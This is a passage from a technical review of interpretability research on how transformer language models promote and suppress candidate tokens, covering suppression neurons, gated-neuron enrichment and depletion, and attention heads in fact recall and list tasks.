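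The shift occurs at about the same depth as the extreme sub-updates that the 2022 test found in a GPT-2 of the same size. Suppression neurons may account for some of those sub-updates. But Gurnee and colleagues summarise each layer by percentiles of skew and kurtosis, which show that the balance changes but not what share of a layer's neurons suppress tokens.

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze sorted the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B, an open model with gated layers. They found 1,319 prediction neurons, 410 suppression neurons and 1,000 partition neurons, mostly in the final layers. Together, these make up less than 0.8% of the total. The counts depend heavily on the cutoffs. Gerstner and Schütze set the variance cutoff so that 1,000 neurons would count as partition neurons. They required a kurtosis above 230, whereas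 Gurnee and colleagues used a cutoff of 10 when they compared skews in the last four layers.

The ratio of 1,319 to 410 is even less certain. The coefficients can have either sign, so Gerstner and Schütze had to guess each neuron's usual sign from the angle between its two sets of input weights, and they describe this guess as not very trustworthy. The OLMo result is therefore better evidence that suppression and prediction neurons both occur late than that either type outnumbers the other at the end.

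Looped language models run the same block of layers several times. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that in most of the looped models it examined, prediction and suppression neurons tend to be in the coda, the final layers that run only once. In one model, Ouro, the repeated block also contains them. The classification cannot show on which passes these neurons suppress tokens, because the weights are the same on every pass and only the coefficients change.

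The neurons' roles may form fairly early in training. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five 12-layer GPT-2 models after 25%, 50% and 75% of their training, looking for universal neurons, which respond to the same inputs in independently trained models. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.71%, and in the last two layers more than 90% of them were still universal at the next checkpoint. Gurnee and colleagues had found that nearly all universal neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. Together, these results suggest that many of these neurons already exist after a quarter of training. Nandan and colleagues didn't sort their neurons by type, so suppression neurons may still appear later than prediction neurons.

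### When suppression neurons fire

Gurnee and colleagues also checked which tokens followed when suppression neurons were active. The neurons that suppress years fire far more often when the next token is a year, such as "1970", so they often suppress the correct token. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. They also think the model's several prediction neurons and several suppression neurons for years work as an ensemble, in which the errors of individual neurons partly cancel, making the combined estimate more reliable.

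A numerical example shows why a model might benefit from pushing down a correct answer. Suppose the earlier layers give years a total probability of 90%, of which "1970" has 50%, but in contexts like this one a year follows only 80% of the time. A suppression neuron takes 0.8 from the logit of every year:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "1970" | 50% | 44.5% |
| Other years | 40% | 35.6% |
| All other tokens | 10% | 19.8% |

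The total for years is now about 80%, which matches how often they occur. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. For the choice between a year and anything else, the average penalty falls from 0.545 to 0.500. The neuron has suppressed "1970" without eliminating it, since it is still the top candidate and the ratio of its probability to that of each other year is unchanged.

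The firing pattern is compatible with this account but doesn't establish it. Years are implausible in most contexts, so any neuron that responds to contexts where a year might follow will fire more often before actual years, whatever its purpose. A better comparison would use only contexts where the earlier layers already favour a year. If suppression neurons remove wrong candidates, they should fire more strongly in those contexts when something other than a year follows.

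Based on these results, Gurnee and colleagues propose correcting the 2022 claim to state that late feed-forward layers build predictions by both promoting and suppressing concepts. The results describe which neurons are present and when some of them fire, but don't measure how much each type contributes to the final ranking.

### Why a count does not measure an effect

A layer with twice as many suppression neurons as prediction neurons may still mostly promote tokens. The classification ignores a neuron's coefficient and the length of its value vector, both of which affect how much the neuron changes a logit. Ten suppression neurons that each subtract 0.1 from a token's logit have less effect than one prediction neuron that adds 2.

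Neurons with the same role can also substitute for one another. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for "communities", groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One community has six neurons in six different layers and makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. To measure each neuron's contribution, they first removed every feed-forward neuron in those six layers except the community and four others that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts. They then removed members of the community in every combination and compared the resulting predictions with the original ones by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

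| Neurons kept from the community | KL divergence from the original prediction |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron restores most of the prediction alone, but removing it from the full community changes almost nothing. Counting the neurons would give all six equal weight, and removing them one at a time would make each seem unimportant. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, and it resembles the ensemble that Gurnee and colleagues proposed for year tokens. But in another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

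Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of all universal neurons in their GPT-2 models to zero. This changed predictions substantially, with the largest effect in the first layer, far from where suppression neurons are common. They report that removing all the other neurons, about 95% of the total, had little effect. This is hard to believe, since it would mean GPT-2 barely uses most of its feed-forward neurons. The result needs an independent check.

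### Sharpening or lowering confidence

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) made the order of the two neuron types part of a general account of how models work. They studied GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and proposed four stages. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next ones build features of the context. In the second half of the network, many components, including prediction neurons, together turn these features into candidates for the next token. In the last stage, which they call residual sharpening, the model removes features that are no longer needed and add noise to the prediction. They identify this stage by checking where suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons.

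If late layers clear away obsolete features, the leading candidate should gain, because those features promote its rivals. This would be close to elimination in the 2022 sense. Lad and colleagues support their account partly with experiments that deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones. Swapping the last two layers made Pythia's predictions very uncertain, while GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. The order of the final layers therefore matters much more in Pythia than in GPT-2, although both have the late suppression neurons. The experiment moved whole layers, including their attention heads, so it can't show what the suppression neurons contributed. Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative.

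Suppression can also make a prediction less sharp, as in the example with "1970". If the suppressed set contains the leading candidate, that candidate's share falls, which can correct overconfidence. Otherwise, its share rises and the prediction sharpens. Gurnee and colleagues allow for both effects when they write that the last neurons sharpen the distribution or make it better calibrated. A neuron's skew can't show which effect occurs because it is the same for every text.

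On factual prompts, the final layer appears to lower the model's confidence in the right answer. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, report this effect in three sizes of GPT-2, a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model and Llama-2 7B, using prompts such as "The capital of France is". They interpret it as protection against overconfidence, since training heavily penalizes assigning very high probability to a wrong token.

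"Suppress" here means that "Paris" ends up with a lower probability. According to Lv and colleagues, attention heads in the final layer add frequent tokens to the residual stream, and the feed-forward layer moves the stream towards an "average" token of the training text. If this average resembles common words, "Paris" would lose probability mainly because the feed-forward layer promotes rivals such as "the". This doesn't establish whether the final layer also lowers the logit of "Paris" relative to the vocabulary average. "Paris" may also remain the most likely token despite its lower probability.

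Some neurons change the model's confidence without targeting any particular token. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied token frequency neurons, which move the output towards or away from the distribution of tokens in ordinary text. They noticed that a model's less confident predictions tend to be closer to this distribution, so moving towards it is a simple way to express uncertainty. Because this shift favours common tokens over rare ones, it should weaken a leading candidate such as "Paris" but could strengthen one such as "the".

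Entropy neurons, such as neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2, act through layer normalisation and barely change the ranking of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that neuron 945 has a counterpart in the previous layer whose value vector points in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine of −0.886). Setting the counterpart's coefficient higher makes the model more certain. Late layers can thus raise or lower confidence without directly suppressing a candidate token.

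### Suppression of a default word

The best causal evidence that late neurons suppress candidate tokens comes from Shilov and colleagues. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and estimated each neuron's influence on the top prediction by multiplying its coefficient by the gradient of that token's log probability. They grouped neurons into communities if they were often among the five most influential in their layers on the same prompts. On ten million further prompts, they tested whether removing a community changed the prediction a lot, and whether keeping it while removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers changed it little. For 10.3% of prompts, at least one community passed both tests in at least one layer, compared with about 3% when they shuffled neurons between communities in a smaller trial.

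One community, with two neurons in the third-to-last layer, makes the word "fraction" and its variants less likely. After "we could conceivably give", the model predicts "fractions" with a probability of 21%, which rises to 74% when the two neurons are removed. If removing them affects only this word, they lower its logit by about 2.4 relative to all other tokens. This suppression is strong, but "fractions" is the top prediction in both cases.

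In other communities of this type, suppression does decide which token wins. Shilov and colleagues define the type, "suppression of a default word", as communities whose removal makes the same ordinary word, such as "salt", "budget" or "engine", become the prediction in nearly every example, even where it is wrong. These communities fit the 2022 description of elimination more closely than the year neurons do, because the winning token would lose if its competitor's score were not lowered.

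It is unclear how common this is. Shilov and colleagues used a language model to label 5,281 communities. 19.5% fell into a class called token suppression, which accounts for 19.6% of the prompts that the labelled communities explain. Another 42.3% fell into the class for common phrases, which includes groups that promote "each" in "each other". But the token suppression class also includes communities that promote a word regardless of context. In an earlier review by hand, these made up about 5% of all communities, so perhaps 15% suppress a default word. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

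The share could also be too low because the search left out the last two of the model's 32 layers, where influence was spread over too many neurons to form clear groups. Communities in the token suppression class are most common in the latest layers searched, and in GPT-2 and Pythia, suppression neurons are most common in the last layers.

Setting a coefficient to zero may also exaggerate how much suppression depends on the text. A neuron that lowers the score of "salt" by roughly the same amount whenever it is active may only be cancelling a fixed excess that other parts of the model add to that score. Removing the neuron would then make "salt" the top prediction in unrelated contexts, as Shilov and colleagues observed, even if the suppression never depended on whether the word fit. Replacing each coefficient with its average over other texts, instead of zero, would keep any fixed correction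 and remove only the suppression that depends on context.

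## Twelve gated models: adding to or subtracting what a neuron detects

Llama-3.1-8B, where Shilov and colleagues found neurons that suppress a default word, has gated feed-forward layers, as do many recent open models. GPT-2, OPT and Pythia do not. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined twelve gated models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, comparing the direction each neuron detects with the direction it writes. In the early-middle layers, neurons tend to add more of what they detect, while in the last layers they tend more towards subtracting it. Neither tendency corresponds directly to promoting or suppressing tokens.

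### A coefficient with either sign

A neuron in GPT-2 has one vector of input weights. A gated neuron has two, a gate vector w_gate and a linear input vector w_in, as well as an output vector w_out, which is its value vector. It adds this sub-update to the residual stream:

Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out

Swish(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z)) is a smooth function much like GELU, which Gemma uses instead. It is close to z for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones, and it never falls below about −0.28. The linear input is unbounded in both directions, so when the gate is open, meaning that w_gate · x is positive, the linear input determines the sign of the coefficient.

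Suppose a value vector has a static score of 0.3 for some token:

| w_gate · x | w_in · x | Coefficient | Added to the token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.86 | +2.36 |
| 4 | −2 | −7.86 | −2.36 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | −0.16 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | +0.16 |

The same value vector raises the token strongly in one context and lowers it just as strongly in another, but such reversals are always weak in GPT-2.

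Neuron 10972 in the second-to-last layer of OLMo-7B can either raise or lower the score of the word "when". Its static score for "when" is strongly negative, so a negative coefficient raises the word's score and a positive one lowers it. The gate opens if the residual stream points away from "when", and the linear input is negative if time-related words such as "timing" and "dates" are present. After "puts you on multiple webpages at", the coefficient reaches −6.14, which raises the score of "when". If the gate opens but time-related words are absent, the coefficient is positive, up to 2.67 in the sample of text, and the neuron lowers the score further.

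The sign of a gated neuron's value vector is also arbitrary. Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the sub-update unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel, but it reverses the neuron's ranking of the vocabulary. The top-ranked tokens therefore can't be read as the ones the neuron promotes unless the sign of its coefficient is known. Interpreting the skew of its scores also requires knowing that sign.

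### Enrichment and depletion

The cosine between w_in and w_out doesn't depend on this convention, since reversing both vectors leaves it unchanged. It shows how the neuron affects its own linear input. If the sub-update is added to x and the new vector is multiplied by w_in again, the result is the old reading times

1 + Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · w_out)

This calculation leaves out layer normalisation. If w_in · w_out is 0.1 and the gate reading is 4, the factor is 1.39, so the neuron strengthens the direction it detected, which is called enrichment. If w_in · w_out is −0.1 with the same gate reading, the factor is 0.61 and the neuron weakens the direction, which is called depletion. A gate reading of −1 reverses both effects but makes them much smaller, with factors of 0.97 and 1.03.

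Gerstner and Schütze sort neurons by whether the cosine between the output vector and each of the two input vectors is above 0.5, below −0.5, or in between. For the gate vector, they use only the cosine's absolute value because its sign is not meaningful by itself. The counts below are for OLMo-7B and include neurons the paper labels atypical of their class.

| Class | Cosine of w_in and w_out | Cosine of w_gate and w_out, absolute value | Neurons in OLMo-7B |
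|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 260 (0.1%) |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 122,347 (34.7%) |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | 847 (0.2%) |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | 12,483 (3.5%) |
| Proportional change | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 23,942 (6.8%) |
| Orthogonal output | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 192,377 (54.6%) |

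"Conditional" means the gate responds to something other than the direction the neuron changes. When the gate is open, a conditional enrichment neuron strengthens what its linear input detects.

A cosine of 0.5 is far larger than chance would produce. OLMo-7B's vectors have 4,096 entries, and the cosines of random vectors of that length have a standard deviation of about 0.016. But at a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the input direction, so even a neuron in the enrichment class mostly writes something new. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin", and they found almost no neurons that simply copy or cancel their input.

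The two input vectors are usually close to orthogonal, yet they can detect the same concept. If w_gate is (1, 0), w_in is (0, 1) and the token's direction is (1, 1), each input vector has a cosine of about 0.7 with the token. An input has a positive dot product with both vectors in only one quarter of the plane, whereas a neuron with two identical input vectors would respond to half of it. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and suggest that it lets a neuron detect a concept more precisely, which might explain why conditional enrichment is much more common than unconditional enrichment.

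### The pattern across layers

In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write in a direction that they also read, so they belong to a class other than orthogonal output. In layers 7 to 11 of 28, the share is as high as 50%. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. The few such neurons in late layers are often proportional change or depletion neurons.

In all twelve models, the median cosine between w_in and w_out peaks in the early-middle layers and drops below zero near the end, so most neurons there write at least slightly against their linear input. The tendency is weak, though, since the median is only just below zero, and in the OLMo-7B table fewer than 4% of neurons have a cosine of −0.5 or lower.

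All the models shift towards subtraction at the end, but their earlier layers differ. In the first layer of a Yi model, 68% of neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. The share then drops almost to nothing and returns to about 25% around layers 11 to 17 of 32. Some models also subtract a lot before the end. OLMo-1B, for example, has many conditional depletion neurons in the middle of the network, with a peak of 1,418 out of 8,192 in layer 9 of 16.

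Gerstner and Schütze propose that enrichment neurons in the early-middle layers add related information about the words in the text, an early step in recalling facts. For example, a neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B fires on "Egypt" and favours "ian", as in "Egyptian". When they projected its three weight vectors with the input embeddings instead of the output embeddings, "Egypt" appeared in all three. Strengthening a representation of Egypt at this depth may help many later layers, but it isn't the same as promoting one next token over another.

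Late enrichment neurons are closer to promotion in the 2022 sense. Neuron 9766 in layer 28 of OLMo-7B raises "well" when both input vectors indicate that earlier layers have already made "well" a candidate in the residual stream. Its largest coefficient, 18.63, occurs on the "Oh" in "Oh, well". Another neuron in that layer does the same for "review", and fires strongly at the end of an e-book's description, where reviews often follow.

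### Depleting a direction and suppressing a token

A depletion neuron weakens whatever its linear input detects, and that can be a direction pointing away from a token. Weakening such a direction raises the token's score. Suppose the residual stream has a component of 2 or −2 along a token's output embedding, and that a neuron changes it by 1.5:

| Before | Added | After | The direction | The token's score |
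|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | Depleted | Falls |
| −2 | +1.5 | −0.5 | Depleted | Rises |
| 2 | +1.5 | 3.5 | Enriched | Rises |
| −2 | −1.5 | −3.5 | Enriched | Falls |

Neuron 10900 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B is a conditional depletion neuron that works like the second row. Its value vector favours "these", while its linear input has a cosine of −0.58 with that vector, and its gate favours "today" and "nowadays" over "these". When the residual stream points towards "nowadays" and away from "these", both readings are positive and the neuron adds "these". Gerstner and Schütze explain this by the phrase "these days". The largest coefficient, 12.79, comes at the end of a clause saying that social media tools "change and come and go at the drop of a hat", where "these days" would fit, although the actual next token is a full stop. This neuron reverses what the residual stream contains, and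 the result is promotion. (Its gate cosine is −0.4992, so it missed the plain depletion class by less than 0.001.)

Neuron 9634 in the last layer, a depletion neuron for "again", is more complicated. In *Understanding Gated Neurons* its largest coefficients had no obvious connection with "again". Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, returned to it with a tool that sorts a neuron's activity by the signs of its gate and linear input. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of its training data. With the signs they use there, w_out points towards "again" and both input vectors point away from it:

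| Gate | Linear input | Share of tokens | Largest coefficient | Effect on "again" | Contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | 67.7% | −5.12 | Lowers it | Next word often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| Negative | Negative | 17.3% | 1.58 | Raises it | "Again" is plausible, as after "once" |
| Positive | Positive | 15% with the row below | 3.48 | Raises it | No clear pattern |
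| Negative | Positive | – | – | Lowers it | No clear pattern |

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that in the contexts with "meanwhile" and "instead", the neuron keeps the model from predicting "again" where a similar adverb belongs. That would be elimination if "again" would otherwise be the model's top prediction, but they don't report how highly the model ranked it in those texts.

When both readings are positive, the residual stream points away from "again" and the neuron partly cancels this. The strongest such case is on "door", followed by "often". Gerstner and Schütze think the stream sometimes ends up near "minus again" by accident, because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. In those cases the neuron raises the score of "again" even though it isn't a serious candidate.

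After "once", the gate and linear inputs are both negative, and "again" is already highly ranked. The gate's slightly negative output times the negative linear input gives a positive coefficient, so the depletion neuron makes "again" even more likely. Swish never goes below −0.28, so a coefficient of 1.58 requires a linear input of −5.7 or lower. These sub-updates are much smaller than the neuron's largest ones, so a search for the strongest activations would miss them. A repeat of the 2022 test that kept only the ten largest sub-updates per layer could also miss them.

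The "again" neuron also casts doubt on how *Understanding Gated Neurons* classified late neurons. The paper's counts of prediction and suppression neurons depend on guesses about the usual signs of the coefficients. It guessed a positive sign for the "again" neuron and so classed it as a prediction neuron, but the measured coefficient is negative on at least 67.7% of tokens. Among OLMo-7B's 13,330 depletion and conditional depletion neurons, the paper counts 274 prediction neurons and only one suppression neuron. Almost all of the model's 410 suppression neurons are in the proportional change and orthogonal output classes. If correct, these counts would imply that neurons that suppress tokens hardly ever deplete what they detect. But the guesses may be wrong for many other neurons too, and *GLUScope*'s sign frequencies would be a better basis for the count.

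The case studies are also weak evidence about typical neurons. Gerstner and Schütze chose only prediction and suppression neurons for them, mostly the one with the highest kurtosis in each class, and all the chosen neurons are in the last four layers.

### The disagreement with GPT-2 and OPT

Gurnee and colleagues report that in GPT-2, neurons that subtract what they detect are mostly in earlier layers. The token detectors in OPT are also in the first half of the network, but Voita and colleagues identified them by when they fire, so they may not all meet the definition of depletion neurons. The twelve gated models have the opposite order, with enrichment neurons early and depletion neurons late. Gerstner and Schütze attribute the difference to the activation function and conclude that gated models have quite a different internal structure.

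The activation function is a plausible cause, since a gated neuron can control whether it acts separately from what it changes. But the twelve models are also newer than GPT-2 and OPT and were trained on different data. Similar results across the twelve don't show which of these differences is responsible.

Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, provide stronger evidence that models without gates mostly subtract. They trained models of 29, 124 and 405 million parameters with GELU, and compared each neuron's value vector v with its "reader" u, the direction in the residual stream that most increases the neuron's coefficient, averaged over a sample of inputs. The dot product

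m = u · v

is negative if the neuron writes against what activates it. In three copies of the largest model, 83.2% of neurons had a negative m, compared with half before training. Among the 16 neurons in each layer with the largest values of m in either direction, it was 98.5%. The negative sign appeared within the first few percent of training. It did not form when the researchers shuffled the order of the training tokens, so it depends on learning the structure of language.

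Oh and colleagues also measured OLMo-1B, which has gated layers. Its 16 strongest neurons per layer write in opposition to their readers through most of the network, particularly in the middle, but reinforce them in the last layer. This seems to contradict Gerstner and Schütze's twelve-model comparison, which found that neurons tend to enrich early on and deplete at the end.

Part of the conflict probably comes from the measures. For a gated neuron, the direction that most increases the coefficient is

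u = Swish(w_gate · x) · w_in + (w_in · x) · Swish′(w_gate · x) · w_gate

where Swish′ is the slope of Swish. If the gate is usually closed, Swish is slightly negative on most inputs, so w_in enters u with a minus sign. A neuron that counts as enriching by its weights can then have a negative m. This situation seems to be common, because Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation in OLMo-7B between a neuron's cosine of w_in and w_out and how often its gate is open. In other words, enrichment neurons tend to have closed gates. They enrich strongly on the few inputs that open the gate and deplete very slightly on the rest.

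The choice of neurons also matters, because sixteen neurons are 0.2% of a layer in OLMo-1B and may not behave like the median neuron. The many conditional depletion neurons in the middle of that model also fit Oh and colleagues' finding. Neither point explains why the strongest neurons in the last layer reinforce what they detect, when the median neuron there tends to do the opposite.

### Evidence from interventions

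Gerstner and Schütze (2025) classified neurons by their weights and described individual neurons using weights and example texts. They didn't test the effect of removing any neurons, but they planned to remove the early-middle enrichment neurons to test whether these build up concepts, and the late depletion neurons to test whether these contribute to the residual sharpening that Lad and colleagues proposed. Gerstner has since co-written a follow-up, *Weakening Neurons* (2026), whose subtitle refers to such neurons' "outsize influence". Oh and colleagues describe it as sorting gated neurons by comparing their cosines with those of mismatched weight vectors, which is a less arbitrary baseline than a fixed cutoff of 0.5.

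In their own models, Oh and colleagues reversed the value vectors of neurons that subtract what they detect, so that these neurons added it instead. The models' output shifted towards common tokens. The subtraction therefore matters for the predictions, but the shift doesn't reveal which tokens the neurons normally suppress, because models also tend to favour common tokens when they are less certain, and reversing a sub-update changes the layer's output twice as much as removing it.

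They examined every neuron in the 405-million-parameter models and found that most act mainly by changing what neurons in later layers detect. Only a few noticeably move the logits, mostly in the last layers. For the rest, a negative token score is weak evidence that the neuron lowers a competing token's logit.

Gerstner and Schütze based their claim that slightly negative gate outputs can play a crucial role on the "again" neuron. Another experiment relevant to this claim, in *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025), disabled neurons that respond differently to very similar inputs, but only where the input to the activation function was negative. The damage built up over the layers, with the strongest effects in early layers. These neurons mainly separate grammatical words such as determiners and prepositions. This is good evidence that models use the negative range, but it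 concerns a particular group of neurons. Nobody seems to have tested whether OLMo-7B would predict "again" less often after "once" without its depletion neuron.

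## Facts, lists, negation and choices: which components promote and which suppress

Studies of particular tasks can show more directly than neuron counts which components promote tokens and which suppress them, because researchers know in advance which token is right and which ones compete with it. When models recall facts or write lists, their feed-forward layers mostly promote a whole group of possible answers. The clearest suppression comes from attention heads, which can use information from earlier in the text. The evidence from negation and from choices between two words is harder to interpret.

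### Recalling a fact

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Their 106 prompts cover ten relations, including an athlete's sport and a country's capital. For each prompt they listed two kinds of wrong answer: other facts about the subject, such as "Rome", and other answers to the same question, such as "Spain". They then used direct logit attribution to measure how much each component added to the scores of these tokens at the last position of the prompt. They found four kinds of contribution:

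- Subject heads are attention heads that read the subject and raise facts about it, even irrelevant ones. When the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country, one of them still raises "basketball".
- Relation heads read the question and raise many possible answers to it, such as the names of countries, almost regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- Feed-forward layers raise many possible answers to the question, as relation heads do, but over a wider range of tokens.

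The feed-forward layers didn't favour the right answer over other answers of the same kind. They raised some sports more than others, but by similar amounts whichever athlete the prompt named. This can still help the right answer win. Suppose four tokens start with equal scores, subject heads add 2 to "Italy" and "Rome", and feed-forward layers add 2 to "Italy" and "Spain":

| Token | Added by subject heads | Added by feed-forward layers | Probability with subject heads only | Probability with both |
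|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 44% | 78% |
| Rome | 2 | 0 | 44% | 10% |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 6% | 10% |
| green | 0 | 0 | 6% | 1% |

The feed-forward layers determine whether "Italy" or "Rome" scores higher without lowering any score. But a researcher who measured only the difference between the scores of "Italy" and "Spain" would conclude that these layers contribute nothing. Chughtai and colleagues make a similar objection to earlier work on sentences with two names, which measured only the difference between the names' scores and so missed how the model comes to predict a name at all.

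Chughtai and colleagues call this kind of recall additive. Several components each raise the right answer's logit relative to the vocabulary average. They raise different sets of tokens, so their sum is highest for the right answer even when an individual component's scores are not. Wrong answers often stay close behind. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", "France" ranks first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. A model that worked mainly by elimination would probably push such rivals further down. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that leaving them there does little harm, because the softmax turns a moderate lead in logits into a large lead in probability.

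Feed-forward layers contributed 30% of the correct answer's centred logit, mixed heads 27%, relation heads 24% and subject heads 18%. The calculation left out several suppressive components, so it doesn't measure total suppression.

In another experiment, the researchers removed each group's direct contribution to the logits. Removing the feed-forward contribution raised the loss for all eight reported relations, by between 105% and 714%. For sports, the loss rose from 0.68 to about 4.0, which means the typical probability of the right sport fell from 51% to 2%. The direct contribution therefore matters, but removing it takes away any suppression along with the promotion.

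The components' roles may be less distinct in larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, some relation heads favoured the right answer because other heads had already copied information about the subject to the words the relation heads attend to. The measurements also leave out what feed-forward layers do at earlier positions, where previous studies found that these layers add facts about the subject that attention heads later retrieve.

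### Listing several answers

Raising every plausible answer causes a problem when the model has already used some of them. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia studied requests such as "List three cities from China", for which a model has to recall cities without repeating one. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct and analysed only the lists in which all three answers were right:

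| Task | Requests | Correct lists, Llama | Correct lists, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 122 | 116 |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 261 | 206 |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 1,285 | 965 |

The numbers for songs and films are low partly because the scoring required titles to match exactly. The main results are averages that weight each combination of model and task equally.

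Yan and Jia projected the output of every attention and feed-forward layer onto the vocabulary and tracked the first token of each of three answers. In the middle layers, attention mostly copies the subject, such as "China", to the last position. From the middle layers on, the feed-forward layers raise all three answers, including those already listed, much more strongly than attention does. From about layer 28 of 32, attention gives negative scores to answers already listed. If the answers are Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, attention lowers "Beijing" before the second answer, and both "Beijing" and "Shanghai" before the third. This result doesn't depend on the choice of zero point, because "Shanghai" also falls relative to "Guangzhou" once it is on the list.

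Feed-forward layers have no direct access to earlier positions, so an earlier answer can affect them only through what attention brings forward. To measure this effect, Yan and Jia reran the model with attention from the last position to an earlier answer blocked, then subtracted the feed-forward scores in that run from those in the normal run. In the late layers, the difference was negative for the answer already given and positive for the new ones. For example, when attention brings forward "Beijing" from the list, these layers score "Beijing" lower and the remaining cities higher. Yan and Jia conclude that the layers amplify the suppression that attention begins.

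"Suppression" may be too strong a word here. If a feed-forward layer adds 3 to the score of "Beijing" in the blocked run and 1 in the normal run, the difference is −2, even though the layer raises the score both times. Yan and Jia describe the feed-forward scores as consistently positive for all three answers, but decreasing for earlier answers in the deeper layers. That fits weaker promotion better than a direct lowering of the score.

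The evidence for amplification is also incomplete. The feed-forward difference turns negative around layer 27, and attention begins to give negative scores at about layer 28. These changes are too close together to show that one follows the other. The feed-forward layers could instead be responding to separate information that "Beijing" is already on the list.

Listing several answers is still closer to elimination than recalling a single fact. If the feed-forward layers promote "Beijing" at every step, it remains a strong candidate for the second answer, and the model has to suppress it. The blocking experiment measured feed-forward outputs, not whether the model repeated answers. A test that blocked only the late attention to earlier answers and counted how often the model then listed the same city twice would show whether suppression is what prevents repeats.

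Yan and Jia also asked whether different attention heads promote and suppress tokens. They counted a head as promoting if its score for the subject or any answer was more than one standard deviation above the average for heads in its layer, and as suppressing if any of these scores was more than one standard deviation below. Heads that often promoted also tended to suppress often, which Yan and Jia interpret as a sign that recall and suppression may not be independent. But a head with large outputs would pass both thresholds more often than a head with small ones, so this correlation could arise without any link between the two tasks.

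### Attention heads that lower a repeated name

The causal evidence for suppression by single attention heads is better in a simpler task. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where "Mary" is the right continuation. In three fully trained Pythia models, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output, and selected the head whose replacement most reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John". They then measured what that head normally does:

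| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the head's attention on the second "John" | 93% | 34% | 53% |
| Direct effect on the logit of "John" | −6.22 | −2.10 | −7.27 |
| Reduction in the lead of "Mary" when the head is replaced | 2.66 | 1.76 | 1.59 |
| Prompts on which "Mary" still beats "John" | 78% | 90% | 99% |

The direct effects are larger than the reductions in the lead of "Mary". The head may also lower "Mary" somewhat, and other components may compensate when the head is replaced. On most prompts "Mary" wins even without the head, so in the trained models this suppression mainly widens an existing lead.

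During training, Pythia-160M learned to promote the repeated name before it learned to suppress it. After 2,000 training steps, it ranked the repeated name above the correct one on 68% of prompts, because a group of attention heads copied the repeated name to the last position. The suppressing head then gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John", and its direct effect on the name was only −0.03. A thousand steps later, it gave the second "John" 85% of its attention, its direct effect was −1.34, and the model had begun to recover. When Dahiya and Blondin put the head's final parameters into the 2,000-step model, the average lead of "Mary" rose from −0.75 to +0.85, and "Mary" won on 69% of prompts instead of 32%.

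Replacing the copying heads also increased the lead of "Mary" over "John" in the early models. Dahiya and Blondin recognise that this might only mean "John" fell, so they also measured the margin between "Mary" and the stronger of two rivals, "John" and a name that isn't in the sentence. This test is less strict than they suggest, because the margin can still improve when only "John" falls. If "Mary" has a logit of 1, "John" 2 and the absent name "Anna" 0, the margin is −1. Lowering "John" to 1.5 improves it to −0.5, although "Mary" hasn't gained on "Anna". Reporting the lead over "Anna" separately would show whether "Mary" had risen or "John" had fallen.

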